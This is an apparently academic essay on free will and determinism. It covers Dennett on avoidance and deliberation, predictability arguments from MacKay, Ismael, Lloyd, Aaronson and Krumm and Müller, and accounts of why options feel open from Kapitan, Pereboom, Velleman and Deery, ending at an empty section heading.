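Dennett replied with the example of a baseball thrown at your head. You see it and duck, and it misses. In a deterministic world it was "never really going to" hit you, but only because seeing it made you duck. According to course notes from Gonzaga University, if Conrad insists that real avoidance must change the outcome, Dennett answers that people can only change the outcome they anticipated. This seems right, and it holds whether or not determinism is true. Even if the future is open when the ball leaves the pitcher's hand, ducking helps to cause what actually happens next rather than changing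 it.

Steward accepts for the sake of argument that you avoided something, but objects that what you avoided, being hit, never happened. Incompatibilists think that determinism would make everything that does happen inevitable, including your ducking, but not things that never happen.

Dennett could add that the ball could have hit you, so your ducking wasn't inevitable either. But that depends on what "could" means, as it did with Austin's putt. The ball hits you in some possible worlds that differ slightly from ours, but in none with the same laws and the same history up to the throw. Determinism leaves your ducking evitable in one sense and makes it inevitable in another, and Steward thinks the second may well be the sense that worries people. Dennett asked by whom it was supposed to be inevitable, since the universe isn't trying to avoid anything. Steward replies that words drift from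 their original meanings, as "impossible" did. It comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we call things impossible without asking for whom.

Steward has the stronger argument here, but Dennett's works better against the fear that foresight is pointless. When the parent declines the call because she knows Liam would change her mind, her foresight is part of what keeps her at home. Dennett called fatalism "determinism with you left out". He made the same point about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, telling Reason that nothing guaranteed it "independently of what people might have done about it".

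### The contrary box

An avoider needs to predict its surroundings. Predicting itself is harder, and several writers have looked for a kind of freedom there.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a choice can be "logically indeterminate" for the person making it even if her brain is deterministic. Suppose a scientist scans the parent's brain as the phone buzzes and correctly forecasts everything it will do until she presses red, but doesn't tell her. If he had told her and she had believed him, her brain would not have been in the state he described, and the forecast would have been wrong. He could allow for this by devising a forecast that would be correct if she believed it, but it would be incorrect if she didn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete forecast she ought to believe whether or not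 she does, although there can be one that onlookers ought to believe.

MacKay's argument works better for predictions of the parent's whole brain state than for predictions of her choice. If someone told her that she was about to press red, she might well reply that of course she was. Luther would presumably have spoken out whatever anyone had predicted.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a device whose behaviour depends on the prediction it receives. The device is a box with a red light and a green light, and when someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other. The table compares it with an obedient box, which flashes whatever colour someone predicts.

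| Announced prediction | Contrary box | Obedient box |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Flashes green, so the prediction is wrong | Flashes red, so the prediction is right |
| Green | Flashes red, so the prediction is wrong | Flashes green, so the prediction is right |

The contrary box flashes green if the announced prediction is red, and red if it is green, so the announced prediction is always wrong. But an observer who knows the wiring and hears the announcement can predict the flash correctly every time, provided she keeps her own prediction to herself.

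In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a contrary agent that has the same information as its predictor and repeats the predictor's calculation, so the result may depend on which of them is faster. Speed doesn't matter in Ismael's version, because the predictor must reveal its prediction before the box acts.

The contrary box seems to conflict with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. If it had to announce its predictions to the box, it would fail, even though the box is a simple deterministic machine. Part of Ismael's solution is that the announcement is one of the causes of what the box does. The intellect would therefore have to predict its own prediction, revise it accordingly, and repeat this without end.

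The rest of her solution is that determinism does not guarantee that such an intellect could exist inside the universe. It would need to know the state of everything, since anything it left out might interfere. But no signal travels faster than light. If a burst of radiation leaves a point thirty light-minutes away at noon, it can affect the parent at half past twelve, and nobody near her at noon can have detected it.

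Ismael thinks this removes much of the threat of determinism, because from anyone's point of view, the facts needed to settle a future event are never all in place until shortly before it happens. But she accepts that in a deterministic universe the complete state at one time fixes the rest, which is all the consequence argument requires. The parent can do nothing about the state of the universe a thousand years ago, whether or not anyone could have known it.

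And nobody would call the contrary box free. A few lines of code are enough to defy every announced prediction.

### No shortcut to a decision

Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing Test for Free Will*, argues that we cannot predict our own decisions even if they are deterministic, and that this gives us the impression of having free will.

His proof treats a decider as a computer program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit, measured in steps of computation. If it hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no. Number all the deciders and all the questions. Now suppose there were a general method, *f*, that always worked out within the same limit how decider *d* would answer question *k*. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. We could then build a contrary decider, *g*, that uses the method to find out how decider *k* would answer question *k*, and gives the opposite answer:

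g(k) = 1 − f(k, k)

This contrary decider has a number, say *c*. Given question *c*, it answers 1 − f(c, c). But f(c, c) is the method's prediction of that answer, so the prediction is wrong, and no such method can exist. Any general way of predicting deciders must sometimes take more steps than the deciders take to decide. Without a time limit, the result is stronger, because no general method can determine even whether a decider will ever reach a decision. Alan Turing proved this for computer programs in the 1930s.

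Lloyd also describes a restaurant in Santa Fe where he used to have lunch with his wife. He would study the menu for a long time, and until he chose, he "felt that anything was possible". Then he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did and as his wife had known he would.

The story shows that the theorem implies little about ordinary choices. It rules out a method that works for every decider and every question, but many particular decisions may still be easy to predict. The theorem also concerns the number of computational steps rather than the time they take, so a computer much faster than a brain could finish first. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist might know someone's decision before that person does. He failed to foresee his lunch simply because he had not finished choosing it and had no quicker way of finding out, or at least didn't use one.

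That explains why people usually don't know what they will decide until they decide, but it is less clear that it explains why they feel free. Someone adding up a long column of figures doesn't know the total until she has finished, and she may have no shortcut, but she doesn't feel that the total is up to her. This seems to be because the total, unlike a decision, doesn't depend on what she wants.

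Lloyd's "Turing test" has four questions for a decider to ask itself. Does it make decisions? Does it make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can it model its own behaviour and that of others, at least in part? Can it predict its own decisions beforehand? A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could pass without being conscious. So the test at most picks out things that would have grounds for calling their decisions unpredictable, and leaves open whether choosing feels like anything to them.

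Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, draw a libertarian conclusion from almost the same construction. They argue that since no algorithm can predict every agent, free will must involve something outside physics that no computer could simulate. This doesn't follow, because the proof rules out a universal predictor, but each agent it would have to predict may be an ordinary program.

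### John the cook

Stephen Wolfram suggested in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that the "apparent freedom" of the will comes from what he called computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to go through its steps. The orbit of a gas planet is reducible, because Kepler's laws let astronomers predict it without tracking the planet's molecules. Wolfram suspected that human brains are irreducible. Selmer Bringsjord objected that an apparently free will may not be free.

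In *Free Agency and Determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2023) try to meet this objection by asking what a prediction must contain rather than how long it takes. They imagine John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment in complete detail and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates the next morning. The scientists then show John that the computer predicted the cranberry omelette he made, and tell him that his feelings that morning had nothing to do with it.

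Krumm and Müller think it matters whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts of his wife to predict the omelette correctly, but not whether it finished before breakfast or a week later. If it could have used some unrelated method, John has reason to worry. But if every successful simulation has to contain a working copy of those thoughts, they were indispensable. And if John is the pattern of thoughts and feelings, rather than the particular matter that carries it, then he produced both the omelette in the kitchen and the prediction in the safe. They call this computational sourcehood.

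They conjecture that many processes have this property, but they have not managed to state the conjecture precisely or prove it. They start from universal computers, which can run any program. Textbook universal computers simulate a program step by step, so anyone can read off its successive states, but others need not. If a program calculates a gigantic prime number and then outputs nothing, a computer that recognises the program can skip the calculation. Another computer might encrypt its simulation, so that no simple rule would recover the program's states. If we allow complicated rules for reading the states, a machine that only counts its own steps can seem to simulate everything, because the rule itself does the computation. Their latest proposal requires similar states of the program to correspond to similar states of the computer, but they have not yet found a satisfactory definition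 of "similar".

If Krumm and Müller succeed, sourcehood would provide a reply to the scientists who told John that his feelings played no part, which is a new form of the bypassing mistake. It would not provide a reply to Pereboom. Neuroscientists programmed his character Plum at birth to reason selfishly, but an accurate simulation of Plum would have to contain that reasoning, so he would be the source of the murder he commits in the same sense that anyone else is the source of their actions. The idea also applies to processes that nobody thinks of as agents. If the only way to predict a storm is to reproduce it gust by gust, the storm is the source of its own path. Krumm and Müller would probably not mind, since they set out to define one aspect of free agency and deliberately left aside praise, blame and conscious deliberation.

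### Could anyone build the machine?

Unlike most compatibilists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it matters to free will whether anyone can predict what people do. He imagines a machine that predicts all of Alice's future choices. She can check the predictions only afterwards, so she can't read one and do the opposite. Where physics allows only probabilities, the machine has to get the probabilities right. Strong compatibilism, as Aaronson defines it, is the view that Alice could have free will even if this machine existed. Weak compatibilism is the view that she could have free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws, though perhaps not in one where someone could build the machine. Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one.

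In "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine", Scott Aaronson treats unpredictability as necessary for free will but not identical to it, roughly as intelligent behaviour might be necessary for consciousness without being the same thing. The unpredictability must be of the kind economists call Knightian, where nobody can even assign reliable probabilities. A radioactive atom doesn't qualify, because physicists know exactly how likely it is to decay in the next hour. Whether a human brain qualifies is an open question for science. It depends on how much anyone could learn about a living brain without destroying it, and on whether tiny details that nobody can measure grow into different decisions.

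Aaronson argues that if outsiders could predict someone completely, in practice and not just in principle, we would understand how she works and no longer need the idea of free will. But understanding how an ability works doesn't usually make us deny that it exists. If a coach could predict every card a bridge player would play because he knew exactly how she reasoned, he would have no grounds for denying that she can respond to reasons.

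A better reason to care about the machine is that its owner could try out different messages on a simulated Alice until one got her to do what he wanted. By Dennett's definition, he would then be controlling her, and Dennett advised people to hide their thinking from manipulators. Unpredictability therefore protects people's freedom against interference by others, even if they would still be free when the machine existed but nobody used it. Aaronson rules out appeals to inner experience because nobody can decide between conflicting reports, and he doesn't offer any of this as an account of how choosing feels.

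### Close friends and storms

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, hold that free will is compatible with complete predictability. Their example is a person choosing which charities to support. Friends who know her values may guess correctly, and one day a fast enough simulation of her neurons might predict her choice every time before she makes it. She would probably feel like a puppet if she saw the results. But if she has strong reasons for her choice, she should freely make it again in the same circumstances, so it is no surprise that others can predict it. They add that unpredictability would not make her free either. On their view, she is free because she has alternatives in mind and decides between them for reasons.

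They base this on integrated information theory, which is disputed. According to the theory, conscious experience is what exists in the fullest sense, and a computer simulation of someone's neurons would not be that person. Krumm and Müller's John would therefore not be in the safe. But one can accept what they say about prediction without accepting the theory. Not knowing how something will turn out is different from being able to affect it. People waiting for exam results, for example, don't know their grades but can no longer change them. Most of the participants in Deery and colleagues' button experiment also seemed to distinguish the two.

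The weather is hard to predict but isn't free, so freedom can't simply be unpredictability, and few of these writers define it that way. Lloyd's test excludes the weather because a storm doesn't model itself. Aaronson hopes to exclude it because forecasters can give reliable probabilities. When they say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Even if some weather turned out to be unpredictable in his stricter sense, he could say that it meets one necessary condition for free will but not the others.

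Predictable people are a more serious problem for Aaronson than unpredictable weather, because his condition would deny free will to anyone whom a machine could fully predict, however well she reasoned. Dennett's account has no difficulty with either. A hurricane may change course, but it doesn't avoid anything, since it neither foresees where it is going nor prefers to be somewhere else, and no forecast could give it a reason to turn round. A warning that she is likely to give in to Liam does give the parent a reason to guard against it.

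## Deliberation and why the options look open

Peter van Inwagen argued from the experience of choosing that determinists are inconsistent. He claimed that nobody can deliberate about doing something without believing that she can do it and that she can refrain. The parent could hardly wonder whether to answer Liam's call if she thought the green button was broken. But a determinist believes that only one of her options is possible. As Levy explains the charge in *Determinist deliberations*, a determinist professes her view, but by deliberating she shows that she believes it is false.

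If "possible" means possible given the whole past and the laws of nature, as it does in the consequence argument, the charge succeeds. Several philosophers reply that people assume something weaker when they deliberate. On their view, an option looks open because of what the person does and doesn't believe. If they are right, this explains the experience for everyone, including people who have never heard of determinism.

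### As far as the hiker can tell

In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) imagines a man on a country walk who stops at a fork to think about which path to take. When a companion asks whether he can take either one, he says he certainly can, depending on which he chooses. He can't yet tell which it will be because he hasn't made up his mind. The companion then asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to choose one path rather than the other. He says he hadn't thought about that, but he isn't, and "as far as I can tell it is entirely up to me".

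Kapitan takes "as far as I can tell" literally. On his account, an option is open in a deliberator's eyes if and only if she presumes two things:

- Efficacy: she would do it if she chose to, and otherwise she wouldn't.
- Contingency: nothing she believes settles whether she will do it.

She need not have either thought consciously in mind. She may simply take both for granted, without being able to put them into words.

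Kapitan's example of Nadia shows that efficacy alone does not make an option open. Nadia is in an ice cream shop and knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, chocolate gives her a rash, and she is convinced that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her, although it passes Moore's test that she would have it if she chose to.

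A determinist can believe that whatever she does is already determined without believing of any particular option that she is determined to take it. Kapitan suspects that people who agree with van Inwagen confuse not believing that a choice is determined with believing that it isn't. For example, a hiker at a fork may not believe that anything will make him go left, but that doesn't mean he believes nothing will.

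Kapitan then supposes that Nadia has 32 flavours left and that an astrologer has convinced her it is already determined that she won't choose one of them, though she has no idea which. On van Inwagen's view, she no longer believes that every flavour is open to her, so she can't deliberate among them and has to go without ice cream. That is hard to accept, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and is more likely to get something she enjoys if she thinks first. If she became a full determinist, she would believe that 31 flavours were ruled out instead of one, but she would have just as much reason to deliberate.

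Kapitan applies this to the experience of choosing. Someone choosing between an apple, an orange and a peach may say she is conscious that nothing makes her choose any of them. Her experience justifies saying that she is free as far as she can tell, but Kapitan sees no reason to think it justifies saying that she is free given everything in the past and present. So she need not be under an illusion if her choice is determined. He adds that people notice the feeling of freedom only when they reflect on what they are doing while deliberating. That may be why none of the twelve people who chose apartments while thinking aloud mentioned it.

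Kapitan admitted that his dispute with van Inwagen might rest on conflicting intuitions that only experimental psychology could settle. Deery and colleagues later ran experiments that appeared to count against his view, since most participants thought determinism would conflict with their feeling that they could choose either option.

### Two doors

Suppose a woman wants to leave a room that has two doors, and she doesn't know that the left one is locked. She can still deliberate about which to use. Both doors look open to her in Kapitan's sense, but she is mistaken about the left one, because she would not get through it if she chose to. Her mistake comes from the lock and has nothing to do with determinism. Openness in this sense can therefore be an illusion on a particular occasion, but not merely because the choice has causes.

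Van Inwagen imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. If openness were only a matter of not knowing which door he will leave by, both would be open to him. Yet he doesn't seem able to deliberate about which door to leave by, but at most about which one to try. Determinists appear to be in the same position, since they believe that all their options except one are closed and don't know which one is open.

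Although Derk Pereboom is a free will sceptic, he argues that determinists can deliberate rationally. In 2008 he proposed two conditions for rational deliberation. The first is that, for each option, the deliberator is not certain whether she will take it and doesn't see taking it as conflicting with anything she regards as settled. She regards something as settled if she believes it and sets aside any doubts about it while deliberating. The second is that she believes her deliberation will make a difference to what she does. For each option, she believes that if she judges it best, then under normal conditions she will take it on the basis of that deliberation. In Dana Nelkin's version, a deliberator must see her deliberation as explaining why she will take one option and not another.

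| What she believes about the doors | Is she unsure which she will leave by? | Does she believe that her decision will make the difference? | Can she deliberate about which to leave by? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are unlocked (she is wrong about the left one) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One is locked, but she has no idea which | Yes | No | No, only about which to try |
| The left one is locked | No | No | No |
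| Both are unlocked, and earlier causes determine her choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The determinist meets both conditions, but van Inwagen's man meets only the first, because he thinks whichever door he chooses may be locked.

According to *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019), Pereboom still can't explain why deliberation would be irrational in one scenario and appropriate in the other. A variation on the doors example shows how delicate the distinction is. Suppose the man learns that an excellent predictor has locked whichever door he is not going to choose. As before, one door is locked and he doesn't know which, but now he can sensibly decide which door to leave by, because the one he chooses will open. It is less clear that he can believe of each door that he would get through it if he judged it best, since one is already locked.

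Pereboom could answer that an obstacle matters if it could defeat the man's decision, as the locked door could in van Inwagen's example. The predictor case has no such obstacle. Determinism resembles the predictor case in this respect, because the causes that rule out the parent's pressing green work through her decision to press red. She therefore never presses green and finds that nothing happens. This difference seems real, although an incompatibilist will say that pressing green is still not open to her.

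### Bok's practical standpoint

Hilary Bok distinguished a theoretical standpoint, from which we explain and predict events, from a practical standpoint, from which we decide what to do. As *Determinism and Luck* summarises her position, people can't predict their own future actions even if those actions are determined, so they can't avoid deliberating, and they have to treat every action they can't rule out as a genuine possibility.

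The same essay objects to this view on the grounds that, if determinism is true, deliberation can't be a way of deciding anything and is at best "a process that will reveal to me what I have been determined to do". It might not even reveal that, because a person determined to do something will do it whatever she concludes. If she decided against it, some other cause would make her do it anyway.

The second complaint repeats the fatalist's mistake of assuming that the outcome will be the same whatever a person concludes, which determinism doesn't imply. The first complaint is harder to dismiss, because in a deterministic world deliberation does reveal what a person was going to do. But it does so by producing the decision. The parent finds out what she will do only by comparing her reasons and acting on the result.

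Bok may also separate her two standpoints more than she needs to. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) traces to Kant the idea that predicting and deciding belong to different points of view, and that combining them is illicit or a sign of bad faith. The idea looks most plausible when someone predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write, since he seems to be using the prediction as an excuse. The paper focuses instead on cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The parent may be quite confident of keeping her promise because she knows how much it matters to her. If predictions and decisions can rest on the same reasons, Bok needs some other explanation of why an option looks open, such as that the deliberator hasn't yet decided.

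### Predictions that come true because you make them

David Velleman thought that a decision is itself a kind of prediction, and he denied that openness comes from ignorance. He held that people have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's theory with Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. Whichever she comes to believe she will do, the extra motive may be enough to make her do it.

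She will therefore do whatever she predicts, within limits, just as the obedient box flashes whichever colour someone predicts. Any such prediction will be right, and she knows this. Velleman called her position epistemic freedom, because she can affirm any of several conflicting statements about what she will do "without risk of being wrong". He thought people mistake this licence for a future that could really go any of several ways. In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton likewise traces the idea to self-fulfilling beliefs and says we will be right whichever of them we affirm.

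On Velleman's theory, a person can be epistemically free even if she has conclusive evidence of what she will do. Velleman borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a doctor announces where a nurse will take a patient. The doctor may know where the patient will end up. But because the nurse will take the patient wherever he says, he would also have been right if he had announced a different place. Kapitan, by contrast, holds that an option stops looking open once the deliberator takes herself to know what she will do.

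Velleman's theory fits some ordinary decisions well. When the parent says "I'm staying here", she is reporting what she will do and also settling it, without first collecting evidence about herself. The theory also explains why options she couldn't bring herself to take don't look open, since predicting them would not make them happen.

One of Fernandes's two main objections is that ordinary predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, and she does so partly because she believes it, her belief is self-fulfilling even though she formed it from evidence. Velleman's theory then gives her the same freedom over this belief as over a decision, so it doesn't explain why only decisions seem free.

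The other objection is that someone can be justified in holding a belief without having been justified in forming it. Tamsin finds out which Christmas present her son Carlo expects and buys it, and Carlo has noticed that he always gets what he expects. If he believes that he will get a toy bear, he will be right, but the same is true of many other presents, so he has no reason to expect the bear rather than something else. He would just be picking a belief, which people can't ordinarily do. Fernandes concludes that Velleman assumes an ability to form beliefs at will, which is at least as puzzling as the freedom he set out to explain.

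She finds accounts based on ignorance more promising, though she doesn't fully defend one. These accounts don't treat decisions as beliefs, so they make no such assumption. But they make the deliberator's ignorance seem rather passive, and Velleman was right that someone making up her mind is doing more than waiting to find out what she will do.

### "If only I had thought of that"

All these accounts concern what a deliberator believes about her options. Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) models the process of deliberation. In its example, Jones is finishing her dissertation and has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Her mind generates considerations, such as the salaries, the quality of the students, the teaching load and the location, and which ones occur to her may depend partly on chance. She dismisses some as irrelevant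 and weighs the others. She could keep looking for more, but her time is limited and she isn't unusually obsessive, so at some point she stops.

A woman choosing between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore thinks of considerations A to F, which together favour Swarthmore, and she accepts that job. Then she thinks of G, and realises that she would certainly have chosen Chicago if it had occurred to her earlier. Even someone who knew all her settled beliefs and desires could have predicted only that she would choose Swarthmore if A to F came to mind, and Chicago if G did too. She would have had intelligible reasons for either choice.

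Dennett put chance at the start of the process because he thought it would be "insane" to hope for a coin-flip after Jones had worked out which job was better. If chance affects only what comes to mind, she still uses her intelligence to decide what to make of it. He took the idea from the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to recognise what is valuable in them.

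The model explains several parts of the experience, including the thought "I might have thought of that", which comes with regret when the forgotten consideration was important. Jones is imagining that G had come to mind, not that she could have chosen Chicago for exactly the reasons that led her to Swarthmore. Most of the 96 students whom Nahmias and colleagues surveyed seem to have meant something similar by "I could have chosen otherwise".

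Partway through deliberation, the matter also feels still unsettled. Jones may be leaning towards Swarthmore on Tuesday, but she can't tell what will occur to her on Wednesday, so she has reason not to treat her leaning as a decision.

Dennett also thought that the decision to stop deliberating often contributes more to people's sense of free will than the final choice does. Someone who tells herself "That's enough" knows that she could have deliberated longer and that she may be wrong, but she accepts responsibility anyway. The parent makes a decision like this when she stops going over what Liam might want and looks at the two buttons.

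None of this requires indeterminism. Dennett admitted, with some embarrassment, that a merely patternless generator would work as well as a physically undetermined one. What occurs to Jones might depend on what she had for breakfast. She would not notice the difference, and Dennett doubted that even a complete map of her brain processes would reveal it. He conceded that the model does little to relieve the worry that determinism is cosmically unfair.

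The model explains less about a choice when all the considerations are already in. Suppose nothing new will occur to Jones, and she knows it. C. A. Campbell would say that which job she takes is still up to her. The unpredictability of her thoughts can't explain that impression, because no new considerations are coming. She also doesn't control whether G occurs to her, so the generator doesn't provide the additional control that some libertarians want.

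### Planning with an umbrella

To weigh her options, Jones has to imagine both jobs, although she will take only one. A small calculation shows why even a deterministic agent has to do something like this. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs 1, and getting wet costs 10. The umbrella keeps its owner completely dry. The expected costs are:

- Taking the umbrella: 1, whether or not it rains.
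- Leaving it at home: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 0) = 3.

An agent that compares these figures and picks the lower one will take the umbrella every time the forecast is the same. But to discover that taking it is better, the agent also has to work out the figure for leaving it behind, so it must represent an option it is not going to take. A simpler machine could follow a fixed rule, "take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 10%", but it would still follow that rule on a day when getting wet didn't matter.

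Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, explains how such a representation works. A causal model consists of variables and the connections between them. Some variables get their values from others in the model, while exogenous variables are set from outside and are free to vary within the model. When people decide what to do, they treat their own choice as exogenous. The model represents what would follow from each choice but leaves out whatever produces the choice.

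Leaving out the causes is useful because they can mislead. Suppose the umbrella's owner checks her records and finds that on days when she left it at home, her average loss from getting wet was only 0.5, less than the nuisance of carrying it. She would be wrong to conclude that leaving it is the better policy, because she left it only when the chance of rain was about 5%. On a day with a 30% chance, her expected loss from leaving it would be 3. She has to ask what would happen if she left it today, and ignore what her leaving it usually indicates about the weather. Ismael's example is that people whose breath smells of cigarettes are more likely to develop cancer, but giving them mints won't protect them.

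A wider model includes the causes of the choice. The forecast leads the owner to expect rain with probability 0.3, that expectation leads her to compare 1 with 3, and the comparison leads her to take the umbrella. In this model the choice is no longer free to vary, because the forecast, her preferences and the way she reasons allow it only one value.

The two models can both be true because they address different questions, though they may seem to disagree about whether she has a choice. In the narrow model, her expected cost is 3 if she leaves the umbrella. In the wide one, the forecast will lead her to take it. These would conflict only if the narrow model implied that nothing causes her choice, but it includes no claim about that. Similarly, a mechanic learns what a piston does by letting its input vary, although the other parts fix that input once the engine is assembled. For Ismael,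 the two models conflict no more than views of a building from nearby and from far away. The wide model is better for finding out how someone's upbringing affects her decisions, and the narrow one is better for making them.

Ismael hopes that this will also remove the fear that earlier causes compel us. She thinks this fear rests on an old picture of causes as forces that push their effects into existence. Under Newton's laws, later states of the world fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones. But the consequence argument doesn't depend on compulsion. An incompatibilist can accept both models of the umbrella and say that the narrow model shows what would happen if the owner left the umbrella at home, but doesn't show that she can leave it there.

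### More than not knowing

Oisín Deery used this account to explain why choices seem undetermined. As he and Nahmias describe in their joint chapter, he combines Ismael's models with research on prospection, the mental simulation of possible futures to guide action. In 2013 Martin Seligman and three colleagues described the mind as continually generating and evaluating conditionals of the form "if I do this, that will probably follow", then correcting them when things turn out differently. Most of this happens unconsciously. People become aware of it mainly when their values conflict and are hard to compare, because feelings then provide a common scale. If so, options should seem more open in difficult choices, as they did in the study Lau and Hiemisch describe.

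Prospection explains why several futures come to mind, but not why they seem undetermined. Deery and Nahmias also grant that ordinary ignorance is too weak to explain this. J. J. C. Smart pointed out in 1961 that when we say a fallen plate could have broken, we may mean only that, for all we knew, it would break. Yet nobody feels that the plate's future was undetermined.

Deery's answer is that people who are deliberating set aside some of what they know, in addition to being ignorant of other things. The parent knows that her choices have causes. She could probably name some of them, such as how guilty she felt the last time she went in to work. But while she plans, she treats her choice as exogenous, so she doesn't use this knowledge. When she judges that an option is open "for all I know", she is therefore relying on only part of what she knows. Deery calls the result rich epistemic possibility.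 It makes her options feel more than epistemically open, and even seem undetermined.

According to Deery, the experience of choosing suggests indeterminism but does not have libertarian content, so it can be accurate even if determinism is true. He attributes the misleading suggestion to how the mind produces the experience. In Terry Horgan's rival theory, it comes from how people interpret the experience.

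Deery also offers an explanation of why most people in the experiments judged that determinism conflicts with their feeling of being able to choose. In this explanation, the participants had been using a model in which their choice was free to vary. When the final question asked them to suppose that determinism was true, they had to fit the same choice into a wider model that allowed it only one value. The two models felt inconsistent, although they aren't. This could also explain the answers about the bonus button. Someone who doesn't know which button pays doesn't treat that fact as up to her, so determinism doesn't seem to conflict with her ignorance.

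One objection is that this explains a judgement, not a feeling. The clash between models arises only when someone raises the subject of determinism, but Searle and Campbell describe how choosing feels even when nobody has mentioned it. Only rich epistemic possibility is left to explain the feeling, and it is doubtful that ignoring causes is enough. In the umbrella example, the rain is also exogenous. The owner considers both wet and dry afternoons and ignores whatever is causing the weather, yet it doesn't seem to her that the weather is up to her. A chess program compares moves without modelling what will cause it to select one, and we have no reason to think that any of those moves feels open to it.

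Deery can account for the rain example by adding the condition that Kapitan and Pereboom require. The owner knows that her deliberation will settle whether she takes the umbrella but not whether it rains. Her choice is the only variable in the model that her planning will set. That would explain why she thinks taking the umbrella, but not the weather, is up to her.

The chess program is a harder case for Deery, because it does set its own move by planning. He could reply that it lacks consciousness, and that every theory of the mind has trouble explaining why any mental process feels like something. That is fair, but he still needs evidence that planning gives people the feeling that their options are open. To look for it, researchers could remind some participants, just before a choice, of the habits and moods that usually sway them, without mentioning determinism. If their options feel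 open partly because they are ignoring such causes, the reminder should make those options feel less open.

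## The sense of being the source of a decision

Planning and ignorance may explain why it seems to the parent that she could press either button, but she also feels that the decision comes from her.

Terry Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham published a well-known description of this second feeling in 2003, which Nida-Rümelin quotes at length in *Freedom and the Phenomenology of Agency* (2017). When you hold up your right hand and close it into a fist, they say, you have an experience of "self as source", in which you yourself move the hand. It would feel alien to notice a wish for the hand to rise and then find it rising, as if by a happy coincidence. It would also feel alien to notice the wish and then watch it cause the movement, as you might watch an avalanche uproot a tree. Nahmias and colleagues point out that Horgan and his co-authors are describing how acting seems, without endorsing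 agent causation as a theory of how it works.

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett gives almost the reverse description, in which we witness only the arrival of a decision. He thought that people add acts of deciding to their picture of themselves "where theory demands them", without having experienced any. Suppose the parent tells a friend that evening that she decided to stay at home. She may remember dreading the call, then thinking of the children, then seeing her thumb on the red button. On Dennett's account, she infers the act of deciding rather than remembering it, because she assumes that she doesn't turn down calls from work for no reason.

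Both descriptions could be right, since one is about moving a hand and the other about making up one's mind. But Martine Nida-Rümelin extends the first description to decisions. She disagrees with Dennett because she thinks people experience a decision they reach by deliberating as something they actively bring about, unlike a thought that just pops up.

### No finish line in the brain

In a passage of *Elbow Room* that a website reprints as *Daniel Dennet on the Illusion of Uncaused Acts*, Dennett compared people to amplifiers to explain why actions seem to have no earlier causes. A buzzing phone delivers very little energy, but it can call up one memory after another and eventually lead to an action. By then nobody could trace all the causes. People notice the large effect and miss the small causes, so they are tempted to think there were none.

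Dennett later added a theory of consciousness, partly in work with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. They argue that there is no single place in the brain where everything comes together and a person becomes conscious of it. The brain works out an object's shape, colour and motion in different areas and at slightly different times, and doesn't then present the results to an inner viewer. Dennett and Kinsbourne call the view they reject the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that information from the senses reached the conscious mind through the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain. Few scientists still believe in his immaterial mind, but many assume that the brain has a place where things become conscious when they arrive.

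Dennett and Kinsbourne's best example comes from an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau in the 1970s. A red spot flashes, then a green spot flashes a short distance away, and people see a single spot that moves across and turns green halfway. But the brain has no information about the color change until the second flash. Perhaps it delays conscious experience until it has added the movement and the color change. Or perhaps people are briefly conscious of two motionless spots, and a false memory of movement immediately replaces that experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that neither the person nor a scientist studying her brain could tell which had happened. They conclude that there is no fact about which is right, because there is no definite point at which an experience becomes conscious. Many processes revise the brain's account of events at the same time, and the version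 people report depends partly on when someone asks.

If this is correct, there may be no exact moment when the parent became conscious of deciding. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Dennett on Cartesian Theater* (2007), finds it odd that Dennett drew such a large conclusion from puzzles about tenths of a second. The objection seems fair, since it may be clear what a person was conscious of during a minute even if nobody can say what she was conscious of during a particular tenth of a second. Someone who spends a week choosing between two jobs has plenty of time to be aware of making up her mind.

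A brain without an inner viewer also has no inner decider. Dennett called the self a "center of narrative gravity". A chair's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, but it helps explain why the chair tips over. People constantly tell themselves and others stories about what they are doing and why, and for Dennett the self is the character in these stories. "I decided to stay" is part of such a story, and it can be true of the whole person even if no single part of her brain made the decision.

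### What a report is evidence of

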